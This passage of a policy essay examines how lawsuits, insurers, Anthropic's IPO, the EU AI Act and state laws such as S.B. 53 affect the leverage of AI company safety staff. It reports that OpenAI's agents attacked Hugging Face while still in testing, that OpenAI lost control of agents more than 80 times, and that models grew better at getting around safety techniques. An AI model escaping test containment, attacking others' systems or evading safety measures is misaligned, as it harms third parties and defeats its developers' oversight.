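Those suits mostly concern ChatGPT's users, but two others concern the attack on Hugging Face. A public interest law group brought the first in late September (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a newer state law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group also alleges that OpenAI accessed the computers "knowingly", but OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

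California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The company responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer faces.

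California is asking for $2,500 per violation, and the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation. Counting 80 losses of control would bring it to $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting 10 million users who saw a misleading statement would bring it to $25 billion. The state also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which could affect the safety team's work more than a small fine.

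The FTC is using the same power over unfair or deceptive practices that gave privacy officers influence. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the 26th. It also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, which it did not name. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

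Anthropic had also predicted that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, after it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Courts can therefore protect a company that restricts the use of its product, as well as punish one that has too few restrictions, but Anthropic has not yet secured that protection.

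### When liability deters

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Suppose a more secure testing environment would cost $10 million and cut the chance of a serious breakout from 3% to 1%. If a breakout would do $1 billion of damage and the company would have to pay for all of it, the environment would save the company $20 million on average. If victims could recover only 40% of their losses, it would save $8 million, which is less than it costs, so a company that cares only about money would not buy it.

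Lawsuits have some advantages over a threatened bill. One senator friendly to the industry cannot block them, and they do not lapse when a Congress ends. A duty to take reasonable care can also cover a danger that no legislator foresaw. But lawsuits are slow. California sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI will probably have released several more models by the time a court decides the case.

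Damages also cannot exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but a company worth $500 billion can lose only that amount, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It would turn down a $1 billion precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. Liability is therefore better suited to accidents like the Hugging Face attack than to the disasters that most worry AI safety researchers.

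Existing law can also make a voluntary promise partly enforceable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models and tested them securely, but failed to follow its own policies. If a court agrees, other companies will have a stronger reason to keep such promises, and safety staff will be able to cite the case when executives want to skip a test. Company lawyers will also have a reason to make future promises vaguer. Anthropic had already described the goals in its new safety policy as non-binding.

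### Written warnings as evidence

The threat of a lawsuit gives safety staff the most leverage when they have warned executives in writing. In the earlier example, executives launched a model despite a 5% chance of a $100 million accident, because a delay would have cost $8 million. If a safety researcher had warned them in a memo, a court might add $200 million to punish them for ignoring it. With that penalty included, the expected loss rises from $5 million to $15 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the executives wait.

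Lawsuits can give an existing warning memo more power, but they could also discourage staff from writing new ones. If the researcher raises the problem only in conversation and nobody can later prove it, the expected loss goes back to $5 million.

The suits against OpenAI give executives reasons to worry about what staff write. California quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. A company that suppresses warnings risks being found out, and Florida's attempt to make Altman pay personally raises that risk for him. This might lead a chief executive to listen to the safety team more carefully, or to prefer not to receive its reports.

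A company can also have lawyers commission its safety reviews, which may keep the results confidential in court. The warnings are still written down, but the lawyers gain influence over who reads them. OpenAI's lawyers probably already have a large say over what it discloses. Bonta's office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it will continue to share information with the state. The public evidence doesn't show whether the lawsuits have made OpenAI's staff more or less willing to put concerns in writing.

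### Insurers and very large losses

Insurers can act before an accident, because they decide each year whether to cover a company and at what price. American nuclear operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and considers assessments by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when it sets premiums. A plant manager who neglects maintenance can therefore raise the operator's premiums before anything breaks. This lets maintenance staff show the financial cost of neglect to executives who don't understand reactors.

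Private insurers do not carry the whole risk of a nuclear disaster. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what operators owe the public after an accident. Operators now buy a first layer of cover from private insurers and would share the cost of a second layer among themselves. The nuclear case shows that insurers can reward good maintenance, but it does not show that they can price a catastrophe without the government's help.

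Insurers have been cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. Some insurers have begun to sell specialised policies. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses that businesses suffer when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy may encourage a bank to test its chatbot, but it has little bearing on whether a frontier AI company can contain its models.

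An insurer can price a chatbot's mistakes from experience. If it covers 1,000 businesses and about ten of them each claim $1 million a year, it needs roughly $10,000 a year from each business to cover the claims. Catastrophes are harder to price this way. Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. The first would want an annual premium of at least $1 billion, and the second at least $10 million. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help to settle the disagreement, because even the more worried expert would put the chance of that at about 90%.

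Insurers normally spread uncertainty over many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. That works less well if thousands of businesses use the same AI model, because a single flaw could harm them all at once. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Insurers can limit their exposure by capping each policy, but the cap weakens their incentive to prevent the worst accidents. An insurer that will pay at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. It would give no discount for a safeguard that only reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $1 billion. Insurance can also make a company less careful if the premium does not depend on its precautions, because the insurer pays for part of the damage.

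For these reasons, insurers seem likely to strengthen the position of staff who prevent common, measurable failures, such as stolen passwords and faulty customer service tools. September's White House accord promised auditors, and if their results could be compared across companies, insurers could do more for frontier safety teams. But companies might then worry that plaintiffs' lawyers would read the same results.

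### Anthropic's prospectus and its shareholders

Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion the following month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A company that hides a serious risk from investors may have to compensate them, so its lawyers have a reason to ask safety staff what could go wrong. Employees can also make a risk hard to leave out of a prospectus. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would describe the possible end of civilisation.

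*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline. Safety staff could quote these warnings to an executive who wanted to cut their budget.

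The length of the risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of pressure to be careful, because a warning protects the company from lawsuits whether or not anyone reduces the risk. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

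Investors also do not always benefit from more caution. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says the ways a misbehaving model could hurt shareholders include legal liability, tighter regulation, lost trust among business customers, higher security costs and slower deployment. Safety teams also often ask for more security spending and slower deployment, so an investor may want a company to avoid accidents but object to the most obvious ways of avoiding them.

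Shareholders can propose that a company report on its AI risks or change its policies, and some have done so at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the founders of both companies control most of the votes, so they can defeat proposals they oppose. Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they can do the same.

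Shareholders could still sell, but a falling share price would not leave Anthropic short of money immediately. It had about $131 billion available even before the listing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it may need investors' goodwill later.

Anthropic's structure offers safety staff some protection from shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the trust as a safeguard because the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. He also thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for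 AI safety. The employees' vote gives staff some formal power, but safety researchers share it with salespeople and product engineers.

A stock market listing may instead weaken safety staff. Executives see the share price every day, and delaying a model can lower it long before anyone knows whether the delay prevented an accident. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and concludes from it that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

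Share ownership also affects what employees are willing to say. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). An employee with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million of them, which would make it easier to resign in protest. But if the protest lowered the share price by 10%, the employee would lose $900,000 on the remaining shares. Threats to resign may also have less influence than they used to, since Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

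The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to tell which of these effects is larger. The founders' votes make it unlikely that outside shareholders will force a change in either direction soon.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union can regulate American companies that sell there whether or not Congress acts. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them and to publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state law. Those harms include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as mass deaths.

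These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but under the Act the European Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until a year later. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the parts of the Act that cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, but companies could reasonably have taken it as a sign that European deadlines can change.

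A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show this another way.

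European law could make American companies more careful everywhere if separate versions of a product cost more than a single careful one. If the tests Europe requires cost $20 million and a separate European model would cost $200 million, a company that wants European customers will run the tests on the model it sells everywhere, and Americans will benefit as well. Other precautions are easier to confine to one region. A company can switch on a filter for European users only, or release a model in Europe two months later. It can also withhold a model from the European Union entirely, as Meta said in 2024 it would do with a model that handled images as well as text, because of regulatory uncertainty.

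The best evidence of a worldwide effect is that leading companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, since these describe how the companies treat their models in general. But California's law took effect only five months after the European duties, so it is hard to tell how much of the change Europe caused. The Act also did not preserve the companies' most demanding promise, Anthropic's commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped about six months after the European duties began to apply.

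Inside a company, the Act probably helps staff who test models and write up the results, because someone has to answer the Commission's questions. But these staff may end up spending most of their time on forms, like the French and Spanish privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed. European officials also face pressure, since the American government has barred Thierry Breton from the country over his support for Europe's online safety law.

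The Act also does not apply to research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market, and the models that recently attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The code calls for its signatories to assess risks during development too, but signing is voluntary.

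## Pending threats compared with enacted minimum rules

European officials can enforce the AI Act even in a year when nobody proposes a new AI law. A company that already has to obey a rule therefore has different incentives from one that hopes to prevent a rule.

Suppose legislators are considering several bills to regulate five AI companies. The mildest would require companies to publish their safety policies, which would cost each company $5 million a year. The strictest would create a licensing scheme that would cost each company $100 million. Two companies spend $15 million each on testing to make licensing less likely, and the other three do nothing. If all the bills fail, the industry has spent $30 million and may spend nothing the next year. If the publication requirement passes and every company complies, the industry spends $25 million every year, including $15 million by the three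 companies that ignored the threat.

The two worried companies spent $15 million, three times what the mild duty would have cost them, to avoid the strictest option. Once the legislature has chosen the mild duty and moved on, they can cut their spending to $5 million and still comply fully. A minimum rule can therefore make careless companies do more but give careful ones a reason to do less. A legislature could keep the careful companies worried by threatening a stricter law after passing a mild one, but many legislators will feel they have already dealt with the problem.

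### A danger to interpret or a duty to cite

Suppose a safety researcher wants two more weeks to finish a test. If the only pressure is a possible law, the researcher has to persuade executives that an accident would make Congress act, and they may well doubt it. If a law already requires the test, the researcher only has to point to the requirement. This works even if the executives see no danger, and even after other bills fail.

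But a legal duty doesn't help safety staff secure a test that nobody thought to include in the law. A researcher who discovers a new kind of danger still has to persuade executives, who can now reply that the company has done everything the law requires. Detailed duties can also overload staff with paperwork, as they did in French and Spanish privacy offices.

American privacy officers had some of the advantages of both a pending threat and an enacted rule, because the ban on unfair practices was permanent but vague. A lasting duty that is broad enough to need interpretation probably helps an internal advocate most, as long as officials check whether the company meets it.

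### Evidence from inspections and required plans

Monitoring by regulators also seems to affect whether companies keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

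Short and Toffel's explanation is that self-regulation draws on managers' own sense of what they ought to do, which heavy-handed enforcement can undermine. A threat may also draw promises from companies that only want to escape the sanction, because promising is the easiest way to do so. Or regulators may have threatened the sites they already distrusted. On any of these explanations, officials should expect less from a promise obtained by threat. The result is only indirect evidence about AI bills, because these sites already had to obey the Clean Air Act.

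Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, compared inspections with discrimination lawsuits. Inspectors reviewed how federal contractors hired and promoted people, and could ask for changes. Kalev and Dobbin combined yearly government data on 814 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with interviews with their personnel managers. They estimated how the make-up of management changed within each workplace after its first inspection or lawsuit.

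In the median workplace, a first review in the 1970s raised white women's share of management jobs from 15% to about 19%. In the 1990s, the odds that a manager was a white woman were still about 37% higher than they would have been without the review. The increases were 30% for black women and 24% for black men.

In the 1980s, after the Reagan administration's staff cuts, reviews became more frequent but much weaker. The number of people receiving back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986. A first review in this period raised white women's share by only about one percentage point, and Kalev and Dobbin detected no effect by the 1990s. Each lawsuit raised the odds for the three groups by roughly 1.5% to 2%. This effect was weaker than that of the early reviews, but it depended less on who was president.

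Kalev and Dobbin think the early reviews had lasting effects because they made employers change their routines, while a lawsuit only made discrimination more expensive. However, only 4.5% of the observations follow a 1970s review, so the most striking result probably rests on a few dozen workplaces. Officials also did not choose workplaces at random, and 18% of the managers who reported a review could not date the first one.

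Recent AI laws mostly require companies to write their own safety plans, an approach that scholars call management-based regulation. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The laws required each plant to review its production and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Using data on just over 31,000 plants, Bennear found that those covered by the laws cut toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

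Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, put the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in the same broad category, although it was voluntary. Member plants reduced pollution more slowly than similar plants outside the programme. Together with Bennear's result, this suggests that planning works better when the law requires it, but the comparison is rough because Bennear counted pounds of chemicals and the Responsible Care studies weighted them by toxicity. Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

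The gains from required plans may fade. A plant is likely to find the cheapest savings, such as fixing a leaking valve, when it writes its first plan, and it has less left to find by its tenth. AI companies may not run out of useful work so quickly, because each new model can bring new risks.

A plan can help even when a company misses its own targets. Kalev and Dobbin describe Jonathan Leonard's finding that employers' affirmative action goals predicted growth in their employment of women and minorities between 1974 and 1980, even though the employers never met those goals. But companies can ignore a requirement to write plans if nobody collects them. In Kalev and Dobbin's survey, 7% of employers required to write an affirmative action plan never did.

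### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a weak rule reduces safety. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical chatbot. Both can make the product safer, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

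The simplest version of the model considers only safety. Let b be the safety the developer builds in and s the safety of the finished product. Suppose each point of safety earns $4 million, which the companies split equally, and the cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount added. In millions of dollars, their profits are:

developer: 2s − b²

specialist: 2s − (s − b)²

Without a rule, each company adds one point of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety of 2.

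If a law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety of at least 1.8, the developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist will have to supply all 1.8 points. The specialist's profit almost disappears, but it still does better than it would by leaving the market, so it stays and sells a product that is less safe than it was before the law.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
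|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $0.36 million |
| Developer must reach 1.5 and specialist 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |

In this example, a minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting back on safety. A minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety, while one somewhat above 2 increases it. Rules for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, but neither would do that much unless it knew the other had to as well.

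Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire in many versions of their model if the developer was already spending money on safety and the specialist was making a profit. The result also depends on the developer moving first, the specialist being able to replace the developer's safety work, and officials enforcing the rule strictly. These assumptions fit a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A specialist may be unable to remove that ability, and few customers would pay extra to have it removed.

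The harm also arises only when the rule applies to the specialist alone. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on developers, so the model is a better argument against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI than against these laws.

### What California and New York require

Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The laws also require the companies to assess catastrophic risks, take steps to reduce them and protect their models from theft. Gallagher's article draws on work by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to the companies' policies.

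Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. CSIS notes that the research group Epoch AI counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count relies on estimates. Anthropic, which has no model in the count, has published a framework to comply with S.B. 53, so companies seem to expect the laws to cover more models.

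Developers usually have 15 days to report a serious incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Neither state requires an outside evaluation, but developers must disclose whether they used one. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote.

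S.B. 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about dangerous or illegal practices, and requires companies to tell staff about these protections. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. CSIS describes California's protections as covering reports to government authorities, so they might do little for someone who loses a job after a dispute about communicating with a private evaluator such as METR.

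The maximum penalty under S.B. 53 is $1 million per violation. A company that skipped a promised test to avoid a three-week delay costing $60 million would come out $59 million ahead, even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine once. The fine is therefore a weak argument for a safety researcher, who may do better to point out that breaking the law could help plaintiffs and alarm investors.

California can also sue developers under older laws, as it did over the attack on Hugging Face. If it wins that case, safety staff may find the judgment more useful than the threat of a $1 million fine.

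### GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's second framework

The effect of a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks depends heavily on the frameworks' wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, however, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

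In its defence, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. If OpenAI's reading is right, it might never have to activate the safeguards, because they depend on an ability it cannot reliably measure.

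No independent body could settle the argument before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and legislators could adopt the same principle for safety frameworks. Companies would then have a reason to write them clearly, and safety staff could more easily challenge executives who proposed a convenient reading.

Google had a similar dispute that month over an updated version of its Deep Think system. Its framework called for new evaluations when an update materially increased performance. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects users had been using this newer model all along.

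Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary under the law, so in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause.

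Companies have a clear reason to separate the two documents. A law that punishes broken promises but lets companies decide what to promise makes ambitious promises more expensive. If a company has a 10% chance of missing each promise and pays $1 million for every miss, it expects to pay $2 million in fines with 20 promises and $500,000 with five. Google similarly dropped its fact-checking commitments before Europe's disinformation code gained legal weight.

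Gallagher expects other companies to copy Anthropic and minimise their legally binding commitments. That could happen, but the compliance framework does not show that Anthropic reduced its safety work, since its voluntary policy still contained more than the law required. The framework does show that safety staff need to be involved in drafting such documents, because a researcher who turns to one after a dangerous test result may find very little in it to cite.

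### Dean Ball's defence of flexible law

According to Gallagher, the AI policy writer Dean Ball defends S.B. 53 and thinks it is arguably a strength that the law does not prescribe particular safeguards. Ball wants technologists to take the lead because he thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also regard fixed barriers as unrealistic for AI and favour management-based regulation.

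This is a strong argument against putting technical details in a statute. If legislators had required a particular test of biological knowledge in 2023, companies might still be running it after their models had begun to pass it easily. Bennear's results also suggest that plants can make real improvements when the law lets them choose their methods.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, but also objects to letting the companies write them. Outside audits would not solve this problem on their own, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its thin compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. Gallagher prefers a comparison with financial reporting in the United States, where a private nonprofit writes the accounting standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have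 proposed a system for AI in which governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

Such a body could revise a test much faster than a legislature, which answers much of Ball's concern. But it would need experts, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies. If the private bodies competed for developers' business, they might try to win it by being lenient, so the government would have to supervise them closely.

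### Whether voluntary policies led to law

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argued that voluntary safety policies would make good regulation more likely because they would show legislators what companies could already do and make serious precautions seem normal. He was helping to refine the idea of such policies at the time, but did not regard them as a substitute for law. He expected some companies not to adopt them, and thought the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. Critics replied that the policies would create an impression of safety and distract people from stricter measures.

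The prediction that regulation would follow the companies' voluntary policies has held up fairly well, since California and New York both built their laws around the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic also published a proposed transparency law to inform the debate. Other influences shaped the laws too. The computing threshold came from Biden's executive order, and CSIS says the texts are similar largely because the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in several of the discussions.

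It is less clear that the result is good regulation. Christiano thought a good policy should specify the conditions under which a company would have to pause. California and New York required companies to publish frameworks and follow them, but not to promise to pause, so legislators copied the part that companies found easiest to accept. The critics may also have been partly right, since Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduce people's interest in much stricter rules.

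Illinois's requirement for outside evaluations shows that legislators can start from what companies already do and add duties the companies did not choose.
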